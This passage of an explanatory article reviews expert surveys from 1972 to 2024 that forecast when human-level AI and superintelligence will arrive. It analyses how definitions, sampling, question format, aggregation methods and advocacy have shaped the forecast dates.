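# Expert opinion on when superintelligence will arrive, and how advocacy has shaped it

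## What is being forecast, and by whom

Superintelligence is machine intelligence that greatly surpasses the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. Nobody has built it. Since the early 1970s, researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have polled one another about when machines will match people at intellectual work. Over the same decades, writers, campaigners and eventually the heads of AI companies have argued publicly that the date is near and that it matters. This history raises the questions of what experts have believed and how far persuasion, rather than evidence, led them to believe it.

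Forecasts varied widely in late 2026. Leaders of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly predicted human-level AI between 2026 and 2029, according to a summary on Wladawsky-Berger's blog (2025). In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave 2050 for a strictly defined kind of AI, assuming it arrives before 2100. The dates differ partly because the forecasters disagree and partly because they were predicting different events.

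### Machines beyond human level

The idea of superintelligence is older than the word. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician Irving John Good (1965) imagined a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he reasoned, an ultraintelligent machine would design better machines than people can. Those machines would design better ones still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He added that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

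Good defined the machine as better than anyone at designing machines, among other things, but this definition doesn't settle how fast it would improve on its designs. Each improvement might be harder to find than the one before, and experiments and chip factories take time however clever the designer is. An explosion therefore needs a further premise, that gains in ability outrun the growing difficulty of the next gain. Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" happen, without arguing for this premise.

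Good also thought it "more probable than not" that somebody would build such a machine within the twentieth century, which did not happen. He opened the same paper by declaring that human survival depends on building it early, so the paper combined a forecast with a plea. His guess about method was better. He expected the first such machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, which is roughly how engineers build today's leading systems.

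The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" in nearly all fields, among which he counted social skills, wisdom and creative work in science. It could be a computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue, and it need not be conscious. He excluded companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things no single person can, they are not intellects, and an ordinary person outperforms them at many tasks, such as holding a conversation in real time. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* defines the term slightly more loosely, as any intellect that far exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Bostrom allows a few exceptions, whereas Good required superiority in every intellectual activity. Both men set a far higher bar than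 most surveys have used.

### Machines at human level

Most surveys concern a machine about as capable as a person across most intellectual tasks, usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI). Members of an online *Superintelligence Reading Group*, working through Bostrom's book, noticed that this description doesn't specify which humans the machine must equal, or at which tasks. It also leaves unclear whether machines would be at human level if they took nearly every job because they were cheap, while doing the work rather badly. If replacing workers were the test, farm machinery would have passed it long ago, since almost everyone once worked in farming.

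Anyone who runs a survey has to define what is being forecast, and the definitions differ a good deal. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom polled experts in 2012 and 2013 and coined the term "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), partly because existing labels such as "singularity" would have tied their questionnaire to one camp. By their definition, such a machine can do the work of "most human professions" no worse than an ordinary person does. They later conceded that they should have specified what "most" meant.

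*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) kept the term HLMI but defined it more strictly. Under its definition, HLMI exists when unaided machines can "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The research project AI Impacts has used this definition in its surveys since 2016, and it is what HLMI means except where Müller and Bostrom are being discussed. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) prints the 2023 version of the question in full. That version told respondents to ignore tasks where being human is itself the advantage, such as jury service, and to estimate when such machines would become feasible, whether or not anyone adopts them. A machine that did most jobs as well as an average worker would meet Müller and Bostrom's definition but could fall far short of this one. All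 else equal, the older definition should produce earlier dates.

AI Impacts also asks some respondents about the full automation of labour (FAOL), the point when machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. In every round, respondents have put FAOL more than fifty years after HLMI, even though the two are close to the same thing in principle. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task ought to be able to do every occupation.

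*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, reports the 69-year gap from the 2023 survey but mistakenly defines HLMI using Müller and Bostrom's mild wording. The survey's respondents saw the strict wording, which is why the gap is a puzzle. Under the mild wording, the gap would look natural, since "most professions" is plainly an easier target than all of them.

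| Event | What machines must be able to do | Cost | Physical work |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, Müller and Bostrom | Most professions, as well as a typical person | Not part of the test | Included, as far as "most professions" reaches it |
| AGI, Forecasting Research Institute | Outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of its useful non-physical tasks | At most five times that of human labour | Excluded |
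| HLMI, Grace and colleagues | Every task, better than human workers | Below that of human workers | Included |
| FAOL, Grace and colleagues | Every occupation, better than human workers | Below that of human workers | Included |
| Superintelligence, Bostrom | Think far better than the best human brains in practically every field | Not part of the test | Not part of the test |

The definitions in these rows cannot be ranked simply from weakest to strongest. A machine that outthought every physicist and every diplomat but had no hands would be a superintelligence by Bostrom's definition, yet it would not meet strict HLMI as long as a human plumber did better work. Strict HLMI covers everything people do for a living, but the machine only has to be slightly better than the human worker.

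### From one date to the other

To turn a forecast of human-level machines into a forecast of superintelligence, one must also estimate the time between them. Bostrom argued in 1998 that this gap would be short, because human-level machines would help build better ones and attract much more investment. Even without better software, he argued, faster chips would soon yield a mind that works like a human one at several times the speed, which he called "weak superintelligence". Engineers could also copy a skill directly from one machine to another, which nobody can do with people.

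Few surveys have asked experts about superintelligence. Müller and Bostrom asked how likely it is that, once high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists, machines will greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years and within thirty. The median answers were 10% and 75%. For thirty years, the median ranged from 90% among people who had attended conferences on AGI to 50% among the most-cited authors in AI. Müller and Bostrom wrote in their abstract that experts expect the step to take less than thirty years, which is a more confident claim than the answers support. The AI Impacts surveys ask a similar question about AI "vastly better" than humans. Grace and colleagues reported that the 2023 medians were 10% after two years and 60% after thirty.

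A person who held both of Müller and Bostrom's medians would give HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2040 and superintelligence a 75% chance of following within thirty years. The 75% is conditional on HLMI arriving, so the chance that HLMI arrives by 2040 and superintelligence follows within thirty years is 0.5 × 0.75, or about 37%. The total chance of superintelligence by 2070 is higher, because HLMI might come after 2040 and the gap might be short. But it cannot exceed the chance that HLMI itself has arrived, which the median respondent put at 90% by 2075. The two medians therefore leave the chance of superintelligence by 2070 anywhere from about 37% to nearly 90%. Anyone who quotes a survey of human-level AI as a date for superintelligence is adding their own assumption about where in that range the chance falls.

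### How many answers become one date

In a probability forecast, a respondent gives the chance that an event will have happened by each of several years, such as 10% by 2030 and 50% by 2045. This respondent's 50% year is 2045, meaning they think the event is as likely as not to have happened by then.

Surveyors can reduce hundreds of such forecasts to one number in several ways. One is to take the median, or middle value, of the respondents' 50% years, the years by which their forecasts reach 50% probability. Another is to combine everyone's probability curves into one aggregate forecast, usually by averaging them, and take the 50% year of that curve.

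| | Chance by 2030 | Chance by 2040 | Chance by 2050 | 50% year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 50% | 75% | 85% | 2030 |
| Ben | 25% | 50% | 60% | 2040 |
| Carla | 0% | 1% | 5% | 2100 |
| Average of the three | 25% | 42% | 50% | 2050 |

The median of the three 50% years is Ben's, 2040. The averaged curve does not reach 50% until 2050, because Carla's near-zero figures hold it down. A plain average of the three 50% years gives 2057. All three numbers are correct summaries of the same answers. If Carla changed her 50% year to 2300 but kept her early figures, the plain average would rise to 2123, while the median and the year the averaged curve reaches 50% would not change. With other respondents, the averaged curve could reach 50% before the median year.

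Müller and Bostrom got a median 50% year of 2040 and a mean of 2081 from the same people. The mean was much later because respondents could choose any year from 2012 to 5000, so a few very late answers could raise it by decades.

Grace and colleagues report an aggregate forecast. Each respondent supplies three points, such as the years by which they would give the event a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. The researchers fit a smooth curve to each respondent's points, average the curves year by year, and find the year when the average reaches 50%. They use a gamma curve, a standard shape for waiting times, which always climbs to 100% eventually and so cannot represent the view of a respondent who thinks the event may never happen. Müller and Bostrom offered a "never" box, which one respondent in six ticked for the 90% mark, but left those answers out of their averages.

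The 50% year is also only one point on the curve. The 2023 aggregate forecast put the chance of HLMI at 10% by 2027 and 50% by 2047, so either year could appear in an accurate headline about the survey.

### Who is speaking

The AI Impacts surveys poll AI researchers who have recently published at the field's main conferences, such as NeurIPS and ICML. They know the technology but, as Grace and colleagues state plainly, have no particular training in prediction. Staff of the leading companies publish less and less at those conferences, and the surveyors think the sample probably under-represents them, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report on the latest round.

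Company leaders and staff are largely a separate group. They see systems that outsiders have not seen, and their salaries, shares and funding depend partly on what the public believes about those systems. Superforecasters, the best of the trained forecasters, earned that name with unusually accurate scored predictions on general questions. Most of those questions could be settled much sooner than the question of when superintelligence will arrive, and few superforecasters build AI. An advocate is a person or organization that argues in public for a view about advanced AI in order to change what others believe or do, whether to warn, encourage or reassure. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a clear example. He rejects percentages altogether, according to International Business Times' *Five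 Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026).

Many people belong to more than one group. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate for work behind modern AI, told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade did not seem unreasonable. Evan Hubinger, who works on safety at Anthropic, put the figure above 10% in a public post, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Neither was asked for a date, but a 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade implies at least a 10% chance that it becomes able to in that time.

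That autumn, the campaigning non-profit Palisade Research published interviews with twelve current and former AI laboratory staff. One of them, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, invited viewers to be suspicious of her because the company pays her. *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, SMARTmania's Czech report on the series, says that Palisade found the interviewees through its own contacts and that Palisade admits they are not a representative sample.

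Bostrom has been a theorist, a surveyor of expert opinion and an advocate, and he once had to clarify that he had been making a case rather than giving his own forecast. He opened his 1998 paper by promising the case for believing that superhuman AI will arrive within the first third of the twenty-first century. Ten years later he added a postscript explaining that he had chosen the word "case" deliberately and did not mean that no case could be made against it. His own probability for superintelligence by 2033 was below 50%.

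## The small surveys, 1972 to 2017, and the dispute over who counts as an expert

Before 2016, surveys of expert opinion on human-level AI were small. Most organizers polled the people at a single event, and several had arranged the event themselves. Different conferences drew people with different beliefs about AI, so the dates they predicted also differed. By 2016 researchers were arguing in public about whose answers should count.

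### The first polls

The oldest of the twenty surveys in AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015) dates from 1972. Michie (1973) reported it in a graph and a few lines in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*. Sixty-seven British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence estimated how many years would pass before a computing system showed intelligence at adult human level. Michie gave no response rate and did not explain how the 67 were chosen. He offered the results only as "samples of subjective opinion" because he thought such forecasts had no objective basis yet.

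Müller and Bostrom reprint five points from Michie's graph as percentages, with 0% for five years, 1% for ten, 17% for twenty, 19% for fifty and 25% for more than fifty. These add up to only 62, so they are almost certainly counts of people. On that reading, 18 of 62 respondents expected human-level machines within twenty years, 19 chose fifty and 25 chose longer, which fits the rough three-way split in AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*. The median answer was fifty years, or 2022. AI Impacts observes that this is at odds with the common belief that early AI forecasts were shockingly optimistic. Some respondents also rated the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. About half called it negligible, and most of the rest called it substantial.

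In 2006 Dartmouth College held a conference, AI@50, to mark fifty years since the meeting there that launched the field. The audience included every living participant of the 1956 meeting, graduate students with US defence research funding, and a few theoreticians. They voted on the earliest date by which machines could "simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence". Of 123 votes, 50 went to "more than 50 years" and 50 to "never". The other 23 were for dates within fifty years. The organizers never published these figures, but Müller had been in the audience, and he and Bostrom later obtained them and published a selection.

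The word "every" may explain much of the result of that vote. On the same day, the audience voted on when people would understand the brain's architecture well enough to build a simulation of human thought. On this question, 14% chose "never" and 46% chose a date within fifty years, compared with 41% and 19% in the other vote. The two groups of voters were not identical, since 110 people answered the question about the brain, but most people must have voted on both.

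The next polls were of people with a special interest in AGI. Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel questioned 21 attendees of the 2009 conference on AGI, using a paper survey that recorded their names. The response rate is unknown. Respondents gave a 50% chance that a machine would pass a third-grade school exam by 2030, pass the Turing test (conversing well enough to be taken for a person) by 2040, and do Nobel-level research by 2045. AI Impacts uses the Turing test date to compare this poll with others, but warns that some people take that test to require no more than ordinary conversation.

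Sandberg and Bostrom polled attendees at a conference on machine intelligence in Oxford in 2011 and got 35 anonymous replies, a response rate of 41%. Assuming no global catastrophe halted progress, the median respondent gave human-level machine intelligence a 10% chance by 2028, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2150. Müller and Bostrom note that this group was more guarded than the 2009 one, though the two overlapped a good deal. That August, James Barrat and Ben Goertzel polled 60 people at the year's AGI conference, and nearly half expected AGI before 2030, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI timelines*. A 2005 survey had a much later median, 2085, for machines equivalent to the human brain. Its 26 respondents had contributed to reports on nanotechnology, biotechnology, computing and cognitive science, and few of them worked in AI.

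### Müller and Bostrom's four groups

Müller and Bostrom tried to get past single-venue samples by sending one questionnaire to four groups in 2012 and 2013. Two of the groups had attended conferences that the pair had organized or hosted:

- attendees of a 2011 conference in Thessaloniki on the philosophy and theory of AI, mostly theorists and often critical of large claims about progress
- attendees of two Oxford conferences on AGI and its impacts in December 2012, mostly people doing technical work and committed to building general intelligence
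- members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, all of them published AI researchers
- the 100 most-cited living authors in AI according to Microsoft's academic search engine, who were older than the average academic, with many from the United States

Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), assuming science continued without major disruption. HLMI follows Müller and Bostrom's definition, which covers most professions rather than every task. Respondents also estimated the chance that superintelligence would arrive within two years of HLMI and within thirty.

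| Group | Replies | 10% year | 50% year | 90% year | Superintelligence within 2 years of HLMI | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 | 10% | 60% |
| AGI conferences | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 | 15% | 90% |
| Greek AI association | 26 of 250 (10%) | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 | 5% | 55% |
| Most-cited authors | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 | 5% | 50% |
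| All | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 | 10% | 75% |

All the dates and percentages are medians. The AGI attendees made up a fifth of the people invited but supplied 42% of the replies, far more than any other group. Their 50% year was 2040, the same as the pooled figure, while the other three groups' fell between 2048 and 2050. The paper's abstract gives the even chance as "around 2040-2050", a range that includes all four groups' years. Müller and Bostrom counted anyone who belonged to two groups once in each, so the 170 replies may have come from fewer than 170 people.

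The groups disagreed about methods as well as dates. When asked which research approaches might contribute most to HLMI, 46% of the AGI attendees and none of the most-cited authors picked whole brain emulation, which means copying a brain's workings into a computer. Nearly 18% of all respondents said no method would ever contribute to HLMI, yet only 4% answered "never" when asked for the date by which HLMI would be 50% likely. Unless they skipped the date questions, many of the 18% gave a date for a machine that they had said no method would help to build.

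About 380 people did not reply, and if their views differed from those of the people who did, the survey's results suffer from non-response bias. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a keynote speaker at the Thessaloniki conference and a long-standing critic of AI, refused to take part, telling Müller and Bostrom that the questionnaire was biased and "a waste of time". People who thought like him may have been put off when they learned from the invitation that the results would go into Bostrom's forthcoming book, subtitled "Paths, Dangers, Strategies".

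To check for this bias, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 people at random who had not replied, from the Thessaloniki and most-cited groups, and pressed them by personal email. Three responded. The one from Thessaloniki gave a 50% year decades later than that group's median. The two from the most-cited group gave much earlier dates than their peers, with an average 50% year of 2025, calculated from the differences that Müller and Bostrom report. They found no support for the worry that non-respondents expected HLMI later, but acknowledged that the sample was too small for confidence. The 25 who still did not respond could include all the skeptics like Dreyfus in the sample.

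### Keeping only the most-cited authors

A reader who distrusts the conference samples might look only at the 29 most-cited authors. Their 10% year is two years later than the pooled figure and their 50% year, 2050, is ten years later, but their 90% year is 2070, five years earlier than the pooled 2075.

The difference is larger for superintelligence. The most-cited authors gave it a 50% chance of following HLMI within thirty years, compared with 75% for the pooled respondents. On the most-cited authors' medians, the chance that HLMI arrives by 2050 and superintelligence follows within thirty years is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%. The same calculation on the pooled medians gives about 37%, with HLMI arriving by 2040 instead of 2050.

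People who quote the survey rarely mention this detail. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, lists the result as "10% by 2042, 75% by 2070", which comes from adding two and thirty years to 2040. That treats an even chance of HLMI by 2040 as a certainty. AI Impacts' summary table mistakenly gives the pooled dates of 2022, 2040 and 2075 for the most-cited authors, so readers would wrongly conclude that being highly cited made no difference to the forecasts.

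The most-cited authors were also less worried. On average they put the chance that HLMI would turn out badly for humanity in the long run at 21%, including 8% for an existential catastrophe. The averages for all respondents were 31% and 18%.

It is unclear how much weight to give this group's dates, because only 29 of the 100 authors answered. The two who answered late had an average 50% year 25 years earlier than the group's median. Ranking authors by citations over all years also favours people with long careers, who may or may not have good judgement about where the field is heading. The group's dates are less likely than the pooled ones to be skewed by enthusiasm for AGI, but no less likely to be skewed by non-response.

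### Etzioni's poll and the reply

Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, thought that the surveys behind Bostrom's book misrepresented the field. In March 2016 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the main AI society, sent 193 of its fellows an anonymous one-question poll on his behalf. Fellows are researchers honoured for sustained contributions. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* (2019), 80 of them (41%) replied. The question quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when "we will achieve" it.

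| Answer | Share | Number of fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni published the results in *MIT Technology Review* that September under a headline denying that experts see superintelligent AI as a threat to humanity. He called 25 years "beyond the foreseeable horizon", so he treated the 92.5% who had chosen "more than 25 years" or "never" as not thinking the danger was real.

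Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had been one of the 54. He and the political scientist Allan Dafoe answered in the same magazine. *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* objected that Etzioni had not asked anyone about a threat. Müller and Bostrom had, and more than half of the most-cited authors who replied gave at least a 15% chance that human-level machines would be bad or extremely bad for humanity. Someone can expect superintelligence in forty years and still think that preparing for it is urgent, as Russell did. Dafoe and Russell compared this to climate change, which few people would ignore just because its worst effects are more than 25 years away.

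They also argued that Etzioni had attacked a claim Bostrom never made. Bostrom wrote in his book that its argument doesn't depend on a breakthrough being near. He had also written that the medians from his own surveys put too little probability on late dates.

The results of the two surveys hardly conflict. Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave HLMI, a much easier target than superintelligence, a 50% chance of arriving by 2040, and gave superintelligence only a 10% chance of following within two years. The median respondent would therefore have put the chance of superintelligence by 2041 well below 50% and, if asked for a single answer in 2016, would have picked "more than 25 years". The typical AGI enthusiast in the sample would have picked the same answer, so Etzioni's question could not separate the people he thought biased from the people he trusted.

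Dafoe and Russell went too far in one place, where they remarked that the headline could just as well have been that 75% of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable. "More than 25 years" was the only box for a fellow who expected it in 2045, one who expected it in 2600, and one who thought it might well never happen but was not sure enough to tick "never". The poll is still useful because it shows that only six of 80 eminent researchers expected superintelligence by 2041, and 80 is a larger group than the 29 most-cited authors. According to *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (Walsh, 2017), the poll's respondents included Geoffrey Hinton, Rodney Brooks and Peter Norvig.

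Etzioni published a friendly response. He apologized for quoting an anonymous fellow who had likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, and agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He stood by his main point that scientists should use data to judge claims about AI risk, and said his poll had provided some.

### Walsh's three groups

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher in Sydney, made a more precise objection to Müller and Bostrom's sample. Only 29 of their 170 respondents were leading experts, he wrote, and the largest group came from AGI conferences. People who choose to work on general intelligence might well expect it early, and they had been the most likely to respond. Walsh guessed that other experts in AI and robotics would be more cautious.

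In January and February 2017, Walsh put the question to three groups, using Müller and Bostrom's definition of HLMI. They were 200 authors from two selective AI conferences, 101 robotics experts, and 548 readers of *The Conversation*, a news site that publishes academics. The robotics experts were either authors at a leading robotics conference or fellows of the engineering society IEEE, and Walsh sent them questionnaires until at least 100 had answered. He did not report response rates for the experts.

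| Group | 10% year | 50% year | 90% year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts, Walsh | 2035 | 2061 | 2109 |
| Robotics experts, Walsh | 2033 | 2065 | 2118 |
| Lay readers, Walsh | 2026 | 2039 | 2060 |
| All respondents, Müller and Bostrom | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |
| Most-cited authors, Müller and Bostrom | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |

Walsh's experts gave 50% years more than twenty years later than his lay readers. He had thought that successes in deep learning, the training of large neural networks, might have brought expert dates forward since 2012, but his experts gave later dates. He also noticed that Müller and Bostrom's respondents came closest to his lay readers, with 50% years only one year apart.

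However, his explanation, AGI enthusiasm, accounts for only part of the difference. Without the AGI attendees, the remaining groups in Müller and Bostrom's sample have 50% years between 2048 and 2050. That closes about half of the 21-year gap with Walsh's AI experts and leaves at least eleven years unexplained. The questionnaires also differed. Müller and Bostrom's respondents could enter any year up to 5000. Walsh's chose from 2025, 2030, 2040, 2050, 2075, 2100, "after 2100" and "never", after judging whether each of seventy occupations was at risk of automation. Judging so many occupations first may have made them more cautious, or the list of options may have pulled their answers towards later dates. Walsh's design can't separate these effects. The experts' 90% years, 2109 and 2118, fall beyond the last date on his list, so they mean little more than "after 2100".

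The lay respondents had just read an article about an AI program beating professional poker players. The article also discussed a well-known estimate of how many jobs machines might take, then invited readers to answer the survey. Most respondents were graduates, and two-fifths earned $100,000 or more. Their early dates show what interested, educated readers thought just after a story about machine success, and a random sample of the public might have answered quite differently.

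### Whether AGI researchers count

Walsh's objection assumes that people who work on AGI make worse forecasts about it. AI Impacts gives two reasons to think so. People who expect a project to succeed are more likely to join it, and people generally underestimate how long their own projects will take. But AGI researchers work on the problem closest to the surveys' subject, and may know more about it than anyone else. AI Impacts applies the same reasoning to AI researchers as a whole, who are probably both better informed and more optimistic than outsiders.

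The best measurement of the venue effect came a year after Walsh's survey. In the summer of 2018, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019, *Forecasting Transformative AI*) approached randomly chosen attendees with the same questionnaire at two mainstream AI conferences and at a joint meeting on human-level AI that included the annual AGI conference. They received 119 complete answers from the mainstream conferences and 45 from the joint meeting. Respondents forecast, in five versions, when AI systems would be able to do 50%, 90% or 99% of the tasks that people are paid to do.

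After controlling for respondents' jobs, region and gender, Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that attendees of the human-level AI meeting gave earlier dates in all five versions and were more confident in them. In the four harder versions, the estimates imply that this group expected the event in about half as many years, assuming the regression used natural logarithms, as is usual. The effect was weaker in the easiest version. Venue, job, region and gender together accounted for only 6% to 16% of the variation in people's 50% dates. Most of the disagreement was among people who had attended the same kind of conference, so a more representative list of venues would shift the median but not produce a consensus.

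Comparisons with outsiders don't clearly show that people who work in AI predict earlier dates. Walsh's lay readers gave much earlier dates than his experts, but the technologists in the 2005 survey, most of whom worked outside AI, gave later dates than nearly every group of AI researchers from that period. Both groups of outsiders had their own reasons for taking part.

From 2012, the economist Robin Hanson informally asked about ten AI experts how far their own subfield had moved towards human-level ability over the past twenty years, rather than asking them for a date. Nearly all of those whose subfield had not already reached that level answered less than 10%. At that rate, covering the full distance would take more than 200 years. Because the question is about progress researchers have watched happen, their hopes for the future have less room to distort the answer. But the answers yield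 a date only if progress continues at the same pace. Of the six experts who commented on the pace, one thought it had been speeding up.

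## The surveys of published AI authors, 2016 to 2024

In 2016 AI Impacts, led by Katja Grace, and its collaborators avoided the argument over who counts as an expert by inviting people who had recently published at two leading machine-learning conferences to take a survey, regardless of their views on human-level AI. AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2022, 2023 and 2024 with nearly identical questions. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, AI Impacts' notice of the latest results, describes the series as the largest and longest-running of its kind.

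Surveying published AI authors addresses Walsh's complaint about samples full of AGI enthusiasts. But most people contacted don't respond, and the answers of those who do depend heavily on how the question is worded. Most of the debate about these surveys concerns one of these two problems.

### From an invitation to a date

The 2023 survey has the fullest published description, and the others used much the same method. Grace and colleagues collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 at one of five conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) or in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. They found email addresses for 20,066 of them, but 1,607 messages failed. Of the remaining 18,459 people, 2,778 (15%) responded.

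The emails described the survey only vaguely. If they had mentioned extinction or superintelligence, people with strong feelings on those subjects might have been more likely to open them. The researchers also offered one pilot group $50 and another group nothing. The paid group had a much higher response rate, and the researchers then offered the money to everyone. Payment gives people who don't care about the subject a reason to take part.

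To keep the survey short, the researchers gave each person a random subset of the questions. In 2023 they received 1,714 answers on high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which is about tasks, and 774 on the full automation of labour (FAOL), which is about occupations.

They also split respondents at random between two ways of asking for a date. Half got fixed probabilities and had to give the number of years until HLMI would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely. The other half got fixed years and had to give the chance that HLMI would be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years. (Other questions used 50 years as the last point. The 40 was a mistake in the first survey, which AI Impacts kept so that the rounds would match.)

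The two formats ought to produce the same curve, but in 2023 the group given fixed probabilities put an even chance of HLMI 17 years away, in 2040, while the group given fixed years put it 34 years away, in 2057. Fixed years had produced later dates in the earlier rounds too. Grace and colleagues say they don't know which format is more accurate, and they give the two equal weight.

One possible cause is that doubters can express their view more easily with fixed years than with fixed probabilities. Someone who suspects that machines will never do every task can answer the fixed-years question with low probabilities, such as 1%, 3% and 5%. With fixed probabilities, the same person must name a year by which HLMI is 90% likely or reject the terms of the question. Some respondents rejected them by typing "never" or "infinity". The researchers entered these answers as 100 million years and found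 that the exact number did not affect the results.

The researchers fit a gamma curve to each respondent's three points. The curve has only two adjustable settings, so it usually can't pass through all three. Suppose someone gives 10 years for a 10% chance, 20 years for 50% and 100 years for 90%. A gamma curve that matches the first two answers reaches 90% after about 35 years, not 100. Moving the curve closer to the third answer pulls it away from the others. The researchers have to decide how to divide the error among the answers, and people who think a very late date is fairly likely are the hardest to represent.

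The last step is to average all the curves, year by year. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both the fitting and the averaging require judgements from the analyst, although the results are usually presented as a single curve. AI Impacts first reported the 2022 result as 2059, then as 2060 after minor changes to the code and data cleaning, with the method unchanged. That one-year shift is small compared with the 17-year gap between the two question formats.

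In the 2023 aggregate forecast, the chance of HLMI reached 10% in 2027, four years after the survey. Because this figure is an average, a typical researcher may not have given that probability. For example, the average would also be 10% if one respondent in five had said 50% and the other four had said zero. The respondents did differ widely, though many seem not to have realized it. When Grace and colleagues asked how far they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the date of HLMI, 44% said "not much" and 10% said "a lot".

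### Four rounds of answers

| Round | People invited | Replies | 50% year for HLMI | 50% year for FAOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Authors at NeurIPS and ICML | 352 | 2061 | Late 2130s |
| 2022 | A random half of the 2021 authors at NeurIPS and ICML | 738 | 2059, later recalculated as 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | The 2022 authors at six venues | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | The 2023 authors at the same six venues | 2,052, of which 1,580 analysed | 2042 | 2098 |

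The forecast date for HLMI hardly changed between 2016 and 2022. Respondents put it 45 years away in 2016 and about seven years closer in 2022, mostly because six years had passed. The date then moved 13 years earlier in the fourteen months to October 2023, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT, and another five years earlier in the next fourteen months. By December 2024, respondents put HLMI 18 years away.

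The details of the 2024 round come from Portfolio's September 2026 report. The researchers sent 19,874 invitations and got a 10% response, down from 15%. They then dropped nearly a quarter of the replies because they had invited those people by mistake. Even this newest round describes what researchers thought at the end of 2024, nearly two years before publication. AI Impacts calls it the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, which seems inconsistent with the 2,778 who had answered a year earlier.

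The 2023 jump is the most important change in the series, but some of it could in principle have come from a change in the sample, since the 2023 round added four venues. Respondents who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else, so a different mix of respondents could move the average without anyone changing their mind. Grace and colleagues checked some of their results using only people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, and found opinions very similar to those of the whole sample.

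The mix of question formats stayed the same, so it can't explain the jump either. Even the format that produces later dates gave 34 years in 2023, less than the 37 years from both formats combined in 2022. The surveys are therefore much better evidence that opinion moved than of the right date.

It is less clear what the respondents had changed their minds about. Both rounds also asked about 32 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song. Expected dates moved earlier for 21 of these and later for 11, and the average shift was only one year, while the expected date for AI that can do every task moved 13 years earlier. Respondents may have decided that the remaining steps were fewer or more closely connected than they had thought. Or they may have answered the question about every task from a general impression of how AI is going, which had changed a great deal.

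Other answers are also only loosely consistent. In 2023 the combined forecasts gave an even chance of AI proving theorems publishable in top mathematics journals within 22 years, of HLMI within 24, and of AI solving a long-standing open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, within 27. These forecasts don't strictly contradict each other, because a machine can beat human workers at every task without solving a problem that none of them has solved. Still, anyone who expected machines to outdo every mathematician by 2047 would probably not expect the great open problems to remain unsolved much longer. Different random groups answered the different questions, which may explain some of the mismatch.

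Each AI Impacts round drew a fresh sample, so the series can't show whether individuals revised their views. To find out, Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed machine-learning researchers in late 2019 and also recontacted people who had answered in 2016. The 50% year for the new survey as a whole was 2060, almost the same as in the 2016 and 2022 rounds. The recontacted researchers' combined date moved from 2062 in 2016 to 2076 in 2019. The panel was small and the change was not statistically significant, but there is no sign that these researchers were coming to expect earlier dates before 2020.

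Comparisons with Zhang's study need care because it reworded many questions, including the definition of HLMI, according to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). Its definition required machines to do only "almost every" task, which is easier to achieve, so the match with 2061 and 2060 may be partly coincidence.

### Why every task comes before every occupation

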